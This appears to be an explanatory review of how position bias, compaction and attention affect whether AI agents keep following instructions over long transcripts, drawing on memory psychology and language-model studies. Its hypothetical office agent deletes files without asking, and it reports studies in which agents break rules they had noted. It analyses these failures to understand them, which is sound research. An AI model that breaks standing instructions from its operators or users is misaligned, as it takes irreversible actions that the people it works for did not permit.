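# Position bias and the persistence of instructions in long AI agent transcripts

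## How an agent's transcript is built and how an instruction can fail in it

Position bias means that how well a language model uses information depends on where that information appears in its input. Much of the research on it uses word lists and long documents, where people and models tend to favour items from the start (primacy), items from the end (recency) and items next to the one they have just recalled (contiguity). The subject now matters more in practice because language models work as agents, using tools to carry out long tasks under instructions that someone typed once, often at the beginning. An agent sometimes stops obeying an early rule, as when one deleted email that its user had told it not to delete without asking, and sometimes keeps obeying a rule that no longer applies. The rule's position is an obvious possible cause of both failures, but it is only one of several things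 that change as a task goes on.

### The agent loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text of roughly four characters each. It uses the sequence of tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool descriptions, messages, tool results and the model's own output all count toward it. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for most of the AI developer's current models.

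*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each call to the model as starting from scratch, with the context window as the only information about the task. The harness, the software around the model, provides continuity by keeping the transcript and sending it again with each call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back, completing one pass of the loop, called a step.

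Because the early part of the transcript goes through the model again at every call, a run's total input can be many times longer than its transcript. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models on simulated office work. When the harness pressed the agents to finish, the median run made 40 model calls and left a transcript of 169 kilobytes, perhaps 42,000 tokens. The median total input per run was 934,000 tokens.

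To save cost, providers reuse the computation for text the model has already processed, but only when the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin explains that Codex therefore tries not to edit earlier messages. If the agent's permissions change during a task, the harness appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the outdated one in place. A rule that a user withdraws in conversation also stays in the transcript word for word, with the withdrawal somewhere below it.

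### An office assistant after 5 steps and after 200

Suppose an architects' office uses an agent to tidy its shared drive and answer letters from suppliers. The system prompt contains the constraint "Ask the user before deleting anything." The user, Mara, asks the agent to sort the project folders and clear the backlog of supplier mail. In step 2, the agent opens the office's filing policy, which forbids renaming signed drawings. In step 4, it reports its plan to Mara and promises to post a list before it moves any folder. Mara agrees and tells it not to write to one supplier, Halden Interiors, until she has spoken to them.

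Suppose the system prompt and tool descriptions take 2,000 tokens, Mara's request takes 100, and each step averages 800. The four instructions then stand as follows.

| Instruction | How it entered | Token position | Tokens between it and the end, after 5 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before deleting | System prompt | 500 | 5,600 | 161,600 |
| Do not rename signed drawings | Tool result, step 2 | 3,300 | 2,800 | 158,800 |
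| Post a list before moving folders | Agent's own message, step 4 | 5,200 | 900 | 156,900 |
| Do not write to Halden | User's message after step 4 | 5,300 | 800 | 156,800 |

The four instructions keep their positions as the transcript grows. After 5 steps, they are spread over a transcript of 6,100 tokens, and the Halden rule is almost at the end. After 200 steps, the transcript is about 162,000 tokens long, and all four are in its first 4%. Whether an instruction is "early" or "recent" therefore depends on how long the transcript has become. Whatever arrives midway through the run ends up in the middle. Suppose Mara writes after step 120 that she has spoken to Halden and the agent may now answer them. At step 200, that message is near token 98,000, three-fifths of the way through, and the old ban is far above it.

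The four also differ in rank. Bolin writes that in the interface Codex uses, each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have, with system highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The filing policy arrives as the output of a tool and has none of these roles. If an experimenter finds that agents follow the system prompt better than a rule from a file, the difference could therefore come from either position or authority. Even a high rank is only a signal to the model and doesn't guarantee compliance. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the model treats their instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration".

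### How the model reads the transcript

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which lets each token take in information from other tokens. For the token at position *i*, the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token *j* that it may draw on, a number that measures how well *j* matches what *i* is looking for. It then turns the scores into weights:

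$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the result for token *i* is a weighted average of the information at the positions up to and including its own. A model does this in many "heads" in parallel, each with its own scores, and repeats it through a stack of layers.

Because the weights sum to one, tokens compete for attention. If all tokens scored alike, a 20-token rule would receive 0.33% of the attention in the office assistant's transcript after 5 steps and 0.012% after 200. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. But tokens score differently, and the exponential magnifies the differences. If the rule's tokens scored 3.3 higher than the rest, the rule would still receive about 0.33% at 162,000 tokens, since the transcript has grown about 27-fold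 and $e^{3.3}$ is about 27. The rule's share therefore depends both on the transcript's length and on whether training has taught the model to score the rule highly when it applies.

Causal masking and position encoding also affect how a token's position matters. Causal masking sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Mara's ban can therefore affect only what comes after token 5,300. Early tokens also have more successors to influence, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a resulting bias toward early positions. Position encoding marks where each token stands, because a weighted mix has no order of its own. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token, while many later designs encode the distance between two tokens. *On the Emergence of Position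 Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses masking and encoding together mathematically and finds that masking favours the beginning more and more through successive layers, while encodings that weaken with distance favour nearby text within each layer.

Some recent models work differently to save computation. In one of the two kinds of attention layer in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model compresses each run of several tokens into a single entry, and each new token attends only to some of those entries and a small number of recent tokens. If the entries selected at a given step don't include an instruction from 150,000 tokens back, the instruction contributes nothing directly to that layer at that step, even though it is still in the transcript.

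### Compaction

A long enough task fills the window. In compaction, the harness saves space by replacing older parts of the transcript with a summary or removing them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a form in which the model itself writes the summary and the harness can keep the last few turns word for word. Other methods clear old tool results and leave the messages alone. Harnesses usually act when the transcript reaches 90 to 95% of the window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). The default is 90% in the testing software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Its standard summary prompt calls for the task overview, current state, important discoveries and next steps, among other things, and a standing prohibition doesn't fit neatly under any of those four headings.

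With a window of 200,000 tokens and a threshold of 90%, the office assistant would compact its transcript at about step 222. With a window of a million tokens, it would do so only after step 1,100. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, the new transcript consists of the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. "Ask before deleting" would remain unchanged because it is in the system prompt. The filing policy, the agent's promise and both of Mara's messages about Halden would survive only if the summary included them.

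Harnesses handle instructions differently during compaction. Claude Code rereads a project's main instruction file from disk after each compaction, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*. Anthropic says a rule that loaded only because the agent opened a matching file goes into the summary with the rest of the conversation, and returns in full only when the agent accesses a matching file again. In Codex, the replacement text includes an encrypted item, so a user can't read it directly to check whether a rule is still there.

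Compaction can delete some instructions, but it also puts the surviving ones in a better position by moving them closer to the current step. A rule that was nearly 180,000 tokens away may be only a few thousand tokens away afterward.

### Two failures and three questions

An instruction persists if it still governs the agent's behaviour many steps after someone gave it. An instruction can fail in two ways, forgetting and overweighting. Forgetting means that a valid rule stops governing the agent's behaviour, as when the office assistant deletes files without asking Mara. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.5 397B obeyed one prohibition 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% of the time at turn 25, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed the same prohibition every time. Overweighting means that an outdated or irrelevant rule keeps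 governing the agent's behaviour, as would happen if the office assistant left Halden's letters unanswered after Mara had lifted the ban. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) deliberately caused overweighting with a reminder that still contained a superseded rule, and seven models kept enforcing the old rule in 74.3% of cases.

"Forgetting" is an imprecise word for the first failure because it suggests a lost memory. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of an agent) and that training improved this, but it doesn't say what went wrong in those runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" both for rules that are no longer in the context and for rules that recent text overshadows. These problems need different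 fixes, and telling them apart requires checking whether the text is still in the context, whether the model can retrieve it, and whether the model acts on it.

A missing instruction is the easiest failure to check for, at least where the summary is readable. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models across compaction and found no violations when the summary kept the rule and a 38% violation rate when the summary dropped it. Even without the rule, the agents behaved acceptably in most episodes, so good behaviour is weak evidence that an agent still has its instructions.

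Retrieval is harder to measure. Zhu and Yuan took conversations in which a model had failed to give an acceptable answer under a standing rule, copied each one, and in the copy asked the model to state the rule. The models stated it correctly in 70 of 79 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the 79, but the other models still stated the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. However, these were ordinary dialogues without tools, and a direct question about the rule is a strong cue. A model that can state a rule when asked may not have retrieved it when writing the failed answer.

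The office runs of Lee and colleagues avoid that objection because nobody asked the agents about the rules. In 98.3% of the violations of rules in internal documents, the rule had appeared in the transcript before the agent first used any of the work tools it later used to break it. A judge model examined 98 such violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning before acting. In those 87 cases, the rule was present and the agent had retrieved it, but the agent still broke it.

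### Four explanations of one lapse

At step 200, the shared drive is full and an upload fails. The office assistant deletes forty old renderings without asking Mara. It also still refuses to answer Halden. Four explanations are possible, and more than one may hold in the same run.

On the position account, an instruction loses force because it is in a weak position, where text has less influence on the agent. If so, moving "ask before deleting" close to the current step, without changing anything else, should make the agent ask again. A compaction that preserves the rule should help too. For Halden, the prediction depends on which positions are weak. If the middle of the transcript is weak, the ban near the start will outweigh its withdrawal at token 98,000.

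On the imitation account, the agent copies its own past behaviour. Developers put worked examples into prompts because models tend to follow them, and Anthropic strongly recommends the practice. An agent's earlier steps can act as examples too, although nobody chose them. If so, an assistant that has asked Mara before each of thirty deletions is likely to ask again, however long the transcript, while one that deleted a few temporary files early on without asking is likely to keep doing so. The assistant is also likely to keep passing over Halden's letters because it has passed over them for nearly 200 steps.

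In the deletion account, an instruction fails because the harness removed it before the model read the transcript. This account predicts that compliance will drop suddenly at a compaction, while the other accounts allow a slow decline. It can't explain the forty renderings if the window holds 200,000 tokens, because no compaction has happened yet and the constraint is in the system prompt, which OpenCode would keep anyway. The Halden messages would be at risk from compaction about twenty steps later. If the summary then kept the ban but dropped its withdrawal, an agent that obeyed the ban would be correctly following the only version of the instruction it had.

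According to the priority account, the model reads the instruction but something else outweighs it. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions through GitHub, and the model followed the benchmark. On this account, the office assistant made its deletions because the drive was full. It should then make the same deletions if the drive is full at step 5, but not if the drive is emptier at step 200, and it may well mention the rule before breaking it. The account fits the Halden case less well, because the same person, with the same authority, issued the ban and withdrew it. To explain that case, we would also have to assume that the model gives prohibitions more weight than permissions.

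## Primacy, recency and contiguity in people and in language models

The position account predicts little about the office assistant unless we know which positions in a transcript are weak. Psychologists asked the same question about lists of words decades before language models existed. Researchers studying position bias in models have since borrowed their tasks and measures, as well as a mathematical model of human memory.

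### Recalling a list of words

In a free-recall experiment, participants see or hear a list of words one at a time and then recall as many as they can, in any order. E. A. Kirkpatrick published the first such experiment in 1894. According to *Associative Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (Kahana, Howard and Polyn, 2008), the memory research pioneer Hermann Ebbinghaus thought the method crude because it constrained participants so little. Later researchers valued this freedom because the order in which participants recall the words is a clue to how they search their memory.

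Bennet Murdock published the classic serial position experiment in 1962. He gave 103 psychology students, in six groups, lists of 10 to 40 words, presenting one word every second or every two seconds, according to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*. He then plotted a serial position curve, which shows how often people recalled the word at each place in the list. People recalled the first three or four words more often than those in the middle, where the curve was flat. Recall rose again over the last eight words, even in lists of 40. The two arms of the curve are unequal, although textbooks often call it a U. Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, describes a small primacy effect and a large recency effect.

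Different factors affect recall of the start and end of a list. Kahana, Howard and Polyn report that longer lists and faster presentation lower recall of the early and middle words but not the last few. Fifteen seconds of arithmetic between the list and the test shrinks the recency effect without harming recall of the other words. Many psychologists therefore attributed recency to a small short-term store, which the arithmetic overwrites, and everything else to a long-term store. But in 1974 Bjork and Whitten gave participants a hard distracting task after every pair of words, including the last pair, which should have emptied the short-term store. Participants still recalled the last pairs better than those in the middle. Later work found that, for a fixed delay before the test, longer gaps between the words produce more recency. An item's age seems to matter mainly relative to the ages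 of the other items.

Rehearsal can explain primacy in people. Rundus and Atkinson (1969), in *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, had participants rehearse aloud as the words appeared and taped what they said. Participants rehearsed the early words more than the others, and the more they rehearsed a word, the more likely they were to recall it.

Researchers also measure the probability of first recall, the share of trials on which a person starts with the word at a given position. In an immediate test, people usually start with one of the last words. But Tan, Ward and Grenfell-Essam (2010), in *Examining the relationship between free recall and immediate serial recall*, found that people tend to start with the first word when the list is short, and increasingly with one of the last four as the list gets longer.

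### Which word comes next

Neither measure captures how one recalled word leads to the next. For that, Kahana used the lag between two words recalled in succession, meaning the distance between their places in the original list. Someone who recalls word 5 and then word 6 has made a transition of lag +1, and someone who goes from word 5 to word 2 has made one of lag −3. The lag-CRP (conditional response probability as a function of lag) divides the transitions people made by those they could have made:

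$$\text{CRP}(\text{lag}) = \frac{\text{transitions made at that lag}}{\text{transitions possible at that lag}}$$

A transition is possible only if the list has a word at that distance and the person hasn't already recalled it. Take a six-word list that someone recalls in the order 4, 5, 2, 3, 6:

| Word just recalled | Next word | Lag | Was +1 possible? | Was −1 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | +1 | Yes, to word 5 | Yes, to word 3 |
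| 5 | 2 | −3 | Yes, to word 6 | No, word 4 already recalled |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | Yes, to word 3 | Yes, to word 1 |
| 3 | 6 | +3 | No, word 4 already recalled | No, word 2 already recalled |

The person had three chances to move one word forward and took two, so CRP(+1) is 2/3. They had two chances to move one word back and took neither, so CRP(−1) is 0/2. One list is far too little data for a stable curve. Kahana used large, older experiments, including Murdock's, which had over 1,200 trials in each condition.

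Kahana divided the number of transitions at each lag (the distance between two words in the studied list) by the number of opportunities to make them. People were about three times as likely to go to an adjacent word as to a remote one, and about twice as likely to go to the next word as to the previous one. They also made the forward step faster. The forward advantage appeared at every stage of recall and was greatest at the start. In 1962, Asch and Ebenholtz had concluded that the order of study had little to do with the order of recall, because only 18% of transitions were between neighbouring words in their original order. But 18% is a lot for a single lag when a person could go to almost any other word in the list.

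Kahana first explained contiguity by proposing that neighbouring words become linked while they are in the short-term store together. A long distraction between words should then break the links. In 1999, Howard and Kahana tested this with up to 16 seconds of distraction after each word. The contiguity effect hardly changed, although the same amount of distraction at the end of a list abolished recency. In a later experiment that Kahana and colleagues describe, participants studied 48 lists and then took a surprise test on all of them. After recalling a word from one list, they tended to recall words from nearby lists next. This effect extended over about ten lists, or several hundred seconds, which a store that holds a handful of words for a few seconds could not produce.

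### A context that drifts

Howard and Kahana's alternative, the temporal context model of 2002, replaces direct links between words with links to a slowly changing mental state. As Howard (2022), in *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*, describes this family of models, the brain keeps a representation of the recent past that changes gradually, and remembering an event brings back the context in which it happened. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) extends the idea. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, give its central equation as

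$$\mathbf{t}_i = \rho\,\mathbf{t}_{i-1} + \beta\,\mathbf{t}_i^{\text{IN}}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is the context after word *i*, a list of numbers that we can treat as an arrow of length one, and $\mathbf{t}_i^{\text{IN}}$ is the context that the word brings to mind. β sets how far each word moves the context, and ρ shrinks the old context just enough to keep the length at one.

In the simplest version, each word brings only itself to mind and no word repeats. A word's weight in the context then fades as more words follow it. If β is 0.7, ρ is about 0.71, and after ten words the tenth has a weight of 0.70, the ninth 0.50, the eighth 0.36 and the first only 0.03.

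During study, the model stores an association from each word to the context present just before it arrived, and another from that context to the word. At the test, the model first compares the context at the end of the list with the stored contexts. The better the match, the more likely it is to recall the word. Contexts stored near the end match best, so recall tends to start there, which is the model's recency effect.

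Suppose the model now recalls word 5. This brings two things back into the context, in proportions set by a further parameter:

- **The word itself.** The context stored with word 6 contains word 5 at 0.70, the one stored with word 7 contains it at 0.50, and the one stored with word 8 at 0.36. The contexts stored with words 1 to 4 don't contain it at all, because word 5 hadn't appeared yet. This part of the cue therefore favours later words only.
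- **The context in which word 5 appeared.** It resembles the contexts of words 4 and 6 equally, with a match of 0.71 for each, and those of words 3 and 7 equally, with 0.51. This part favours neighbours on both sides.

The mixture reproduces the human pattern, in which recall moves to neighbouring words more often than to distant ones, and forward more often than backward. The equation then updates the context again, and the cycle repeats. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in perfect order. At a moderate value such as 0.7, it skips words and jumps back, as people do.

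Drift alone can't explain primacy, because the first word leaves the weakest trace in the final context. Kahana ran into a similar problem in 1996 when he tried to fix an older model based on a short-term store. A new rehearsal rule made the model fit the contiguity data much better but eliminated its primacy effect, so he had to give early words extra weight to restore it. This suggests that primacy and contiguity in people probably have at least partly separate causes, and the same holds for language models.

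### Induction heads as a kind of recall

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a transcript contains "Halden Interiors" and the word "Halden" appears again, the head raises the probability the model assigns to "Interiors" coming next. Researchers look for these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. The model can't predict the tokens in the first copy, but it can predict each token in the second by checking what followed the preceding token in the first.

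Ji-An and colleagues show that one form of this mechanism, which uses two heads in successive layers, closely matches CMR. The first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position. The second uses that position to find the following token and copies it. The corresponding steps in CMR are to retrieve the context in which a word appeared, let that context move on, and use it to retrieve the next word. The language model's representation of position plays the role of the mental context. The main difference is that an ideal induction head moves forward by exactly one token, while the human context is blurred, so several neighbours match it to some degree.

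Another form of induction head gets the same result without looking up a position. Its first head labels every token with the token before it, and its second head searches for a label that matches the current token. A model that completes repeated sequences may therefore be using a mechanism similar to human recall or a rather different one, and we can't determine which from its output alone.

Ji-An and colleagues measured how attention depends on lag in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In the head with the strongest induction behaviour, attention was higher near the earlier copy of the current token than far from it, and higher after that copy than before it, as in human recall. In larger models, they found heads resembling CMR mostly in the middle and late layers, and disabling these heads suggested that they help a model learn from its prompt. In recall data from 171 people, the best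 performers came closer to the models' pattern than the rest did, with a sharper curve and a stronger preference for forward steps.

### How much contiguity models show

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, measured how far attention extends around the first occurrence of a repeated token. They trained their own versions of GPT-2, gave them 500 common tokens in random order followed by the same 500 again, and recorded how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the tokens around its first occurrence. For the attention heads with the highest score at lag +1, the position just after the first occurrence, they subtracted the general preference for recent text and fitted the curve $ae^{-t/\tau}$ to the positive lags, where *t* is the lag and τ measures how slowly attention falls off.

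For models trained on Wikipedia text, τ settled at about three tokens. A token four places after the match therefore receives 37% as much of this extra attention as the token one place after it, and a token ten places after it receives 5%. Mistry and colleagues saw no gradual falloff before the match. Because they had selected heads that peak at +1, the new finding is how narrow the forward peak is. The average step in the office assistant's transcript is 800 tokens long. A falloff over three tokens can link the words of a phrase, but it can't lead the model from one episode to the next, as contiguity does for people across minutes. The heads of models trained on a larger sample of web text had more irregular curves, and the researchers didn't fit a time constant to them, so the figure of three tokens may not hold for other training data.

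Attention inside a head doesn't necessarily affect what a model writes. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, therefore looked at the output of four larger models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle. They measured the probability the model assigned to each word in the list as the next word, and averaged over 5,000 shufflings to cancel out the effect of the words' meanings.

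Five of the eight model versions tested showed a clear peak at the word that had followed the repeated word. Neighbouring words got almost no boost, apart from the repeated word itself in some versions. Llama's curve was nearly flat. The base version of Mistral peaked at the repeated word itself, and instruction training moved the peak to the next word. Three of the models also had a slight bias toward words near the end of the list.

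Bajaj and colleagues then disabled induction heads, beginning with the strongest. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, the probability of the following word fell from 4.3% with one head disabled to 1.4% with 100 disabled. In Qwen it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%. Disabling randomly chosen heads usually raised the probability, perhaps because some other heads work against copying. The team also gave Llama and Qwen ten examples of 14-letter lists to repeat in order, and disabling induction heads again did more harm than disabling random ones. Mistral and Gemma hadn't learned that task reliably.

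These experiments are fairly good evidence that induction heads produce the forward step. But people who recall a word go on to its neighbours on either side, more often the one that came after it, while the models mostly recite the rest of the sequence or show no clear pattern.

### Which occurrence wins

The same word may occur hundreds of times in a long transcript, and a copying mechanism has to favour some occurrences over others. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in seven models in *Beyond Semantics*. Four were transformers, and the other three, Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and Recurrent-Gemma, belong to a family of models that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state.

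In the first experiment, one token, the anchor, appeared several times, each time followed by a stretch of random tokens, and then once more at the very end. The question was which of the tokens that had followed the anchor the model would now predict. By averaging over thousands of random prompts, Bajaj and colleagues made sure that only position could distinguish the candidates. All seven models favoured tokens that had followed the anchor, but each had its own preference among them:

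| Model | Occurrences it favoured |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Late ones |
| Falcon-Mamba | Early ones |
| Recurrent-Gemma | Both ends |
| Gemma | The middle when the anchor appeared only a few times, later ones when it appeared more often |

The second experiment is a little closer to an agent's situation. The prompt contained five short episodes, separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode consisted of a unique cue token, the shared anchor, and a unique target token. The prompt ended with one of the cues and the anchor, and the correct answer was the target from that cue's episode. Most models gave the correct target the highest probability for most episode positions. The probabilities of the other targets often rose a little too, since their episodes shared the anchor.

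Bajaj and colleagues report that Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Recurrent-Gemma retrieved episodes near the end of the prompt better than earlier ones, which is a recency effect rather than a dip in the middle. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba did worse when the episode was near the end. These results don't match the paper's abstract very well, which describes retrieval as reliably weakest for episodes in the middle of the prompt. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that retrieval is always weak in the middle of a prompt.

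Disabling heads also had very small effects in absolute terms, though their direction was fairly consistent. Across four transformers, with four different numbers of heads removed, removing induction heads lowered the first experiment's copying signal more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. The median difference in probability was 0.000035, and the largest was 0.00023. Small probabilities are expected here because random tokens give a model little basis for predicting what comes next. But a difference this small is little evidence about whether a model will follow a plainly worded instruction in ordinary text, and Bajaj and colleagues describe random tokens as a simplified setting.

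### Masking, sinks and training

A transformer doesn't rehearse a list while reading it, so rehearsal can't explain its primacy effect. One possible cause is the bias toward early positions that causal masking produces. Another is the attention sink, an early token that draws a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning.

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is available to every later one. Ji-An and colleagues examined an induction head in GPT-2 small that behaved this way. During the first copy of a random sequence, when there was nothing to match, the head attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token. During the second copy, its attention shifted to the matching positions.

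Causal masking and attention sinks both favour the start of the context. Recency may come from what models learn during training, since the words needed to predict the next one are often close by in ordinary text. Psychologists have similarly argued that human forgetting roughly follows the rate at which old information in news articles and emails becomes relevant again, which would make recency a sensible adaptation to the world.

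Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this explanation by training models from random weights on memory tasks alone, so that they controlled everything the models learned. They used the designs of GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. For each task, the models went through 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns 25 times.

In Salvatore and colleagues' free-recall task, a model had to output the entire list in any order. They shuffled the correct answers, so training didn't reward any particular starting point. In the other task, running span, a cue at the end of the list asked for the last *n* words, with *n* between 1 and 7. Every answer therefore included the final word, but the seventh from the end was included only when *n* was 7. A third group of models had to do both tasks.

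To find attention sinks, they computed the average attention that token *k* receives from itself and all later tokens in a sequence of length *T*. In the notation of the attention formula above, this is

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} w_{ik}$$

A head counted as having a sink if, by this average, the first token received more than 80% of its attention. The researchers then disrupted attention throughout the layers that contained such heads and reran the tests.

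| Training task | Recall before the disruption | Recall after the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect; the models start at the beginning and move forward | Lower across the list, with the largest loss at the first token |
| Running span | Better for words closer to the end | No significant change |
| Both together | U-shaped in the GPT-2 models; near-perfect in Llama, which starts from either end | The GPT-2 models lose the U shape and recall less throughout; Llama loses only the beginning |

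The recency result is close to what one would expect from the training data. The U shape is more interesting, because the combined task required every word in the list and the GPT-2 models still neglected the middle. A mixture of demands was enough to produce this shape, without natural text or documents with important introductions or conclusions.

After training on free recall alone, the models recalled almost every word, so accuracy hardly differed between the beginning and the middle of the list. They showed a primacy effect only in the order of output, where they began with the first words. That fits the human measure of first recall, but an agent that can retrieve every rule and merely lists the oldest first doesn't have a persistence problem.

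To test whether causal processing was responsible, Salvatore and colleagues gave the free-recall task to two other designs. A recurrent network, which reads the list in order, recalled the beginning almost perfectly and later items less well. T5, a transformer whose encoder attends in both directions, had a flat recall curve and was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. They conclude that primacy requires both a task that demands the entire list and a model that reads in one direction. That is plausible, but the two networks differ in much more than reading direction, and a GPT-2 model with only its causal mask removed would be a cleaner test.

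Disrupting an entire attention layer is also an imprecise way to remove a sink, because it impairs the other heads in that layer. Salvatore and colleagues partly address this with a control. Disrupting attention at other positions lowered recall only near those positions, whereas disrupting it at the first token lowered recall across the list. The first token therefore seems to help recall in general, in addition to favouring its neighbours. But sinks can't be the only cause of primacy, because Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads to form a sink, favoured early occurrences in the experiments of Bajaj and colleagues.

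Salvatore and colleagues repeated their work with a task closer to ordinary language-model training. The models saw a list of symbols, then a short piece of it, and had to fill in what followed. When one piece could come from anywhere in the list and a second came mostly from near the end, the GPT-2 models again developed a U-shaped curve, and Llama a much shallower one. Disrupting the attention sinks again mattered only where the task required the entire list, and it made no significant difference to Llama when all positions were sampled evenly.

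The paper attributes Llama's flatter curves to its greater complexity, in line with earlier findings that larger models neglect the middle less. Size may not be the whole reason, as GPT-2 Large isn't much smaller and Llama's design is several years newer. If position bias depends on what training demands, a developer could change it by training a model on long tasks in which success depends on early instructions. OpenAI's report that training improved its models' memory for instructions on long runs is compatible with this. A curve measured on one model may then not describe its successor.

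### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person in a free-recall experiment no longer has the list, while a transformer with full attention can access the entire transcript at each step, so long as the harness hasn't removed anything. When such a model fails to use a passage from the middle, it has failed to select it, and the right cue can still get the model to use it. Full-attention transformers have no close counterpart to the human short-term store. The compressed states of the Mamba family are perhaps a better match, because they can lose information the model has read.

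Delays also affect people and agents differently. Fifteen seconds of arithmetic disrupts recency in people because it keeps their minds busy. If a user takes a weekend to answer an agent, the transcript doesn't grow, so every instruction stays as close to the end as it was on Friday. Two hundred short tool results push those instructions further back in a few minutes. People also strengthen their memory of the first items in a list by rehearsing them, while an agent rehearses a rule only if its harness repeats it or the agent writes it out again.

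Primacy and recency describe both people and language models, though the profile differs from model to model. Contiguity carries over only in part, because in models it is narrower and runs mostly forward. People and models may be most alike in their errors. In a study by Zaromb and colleagues, summarised by Kahana and colleagues, people were asked to recall only the latest list, which included some words from earlier lists. After recalling one of those repeated words, people were more likely to produce a wrong word from an old list, typically one that had stood near the repeated word there, because the shared cue had brought back the wrong episode. The small rises for competing targets in the five-episode experiment look like the same kind of interference.

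The Halden instructions are prone to such interference. When a new letter from Halden arrives at step 200, the name matches Mara's early ban, her later permission, and every step in between at which the assistant passed over a letter from the same firm. A model that favours early occurrences would lean toward the ban, while one that favours recent occurrences would lean toward the permission, or toward its own latest refusal if that came later. The rule "Ask before deleting" shares no words with a report of a full drive or a failed upload, so a head that matches identical tokens cannot find the rule until the assistant is already writing the word "delete". Whether the rule has any influence before then depends on heads that respond to meaning, and experiments with random words deliberately average out the effects of meaning.

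## The position account: the instruction stands in a weak place

The position account holds that the office assistant deleted forty renderings because the instruction "ask before deleting" was in a part of the transcript that had little influence on the assistant. The best-known evidence comes from tests in which a model has to find a fact in a long text. People often cite these tests as if they were about instructions, and the results have changed a great deal since the first tests.

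### One answer among twenty documents

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), whose paper *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* lent its title to the later one by Salvatore and colleagues. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. For each question, they gave the model that paragraph along with 9, 19 or 29 others, which a search system had picked as the most relevant paragraphs that did not contain the answer. The question came last. By moving the right paragraph around among the others, they could see how much its place mattered. With twenty paragraphs, the models answered this share of the questions correctly:

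| Model | Answer in 1st paragraph | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No paragraphs at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first to tenth place, and it did slightly worse there than when it answered from memory with no paragraphs. Claude-1.3 varied by only about four points. LongChat did much better when the answer was near the start than in the middle, but hardly any better when it was near the end. The texts were also short by today's standards. Twenty paragraphs came to about 3,000 tokens, roughly what the office assistant has in its context after its first step.

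The U-shaped curve persisted when Liu and colleagues used random paragraphs as distractors, and when they shuffled the distractors and told the model that the order was random. GPT-4 scored higher but had the same curve. Among the Llama-2 models, only the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters had it, while the 7-billion version was biased only towards the end of the input.

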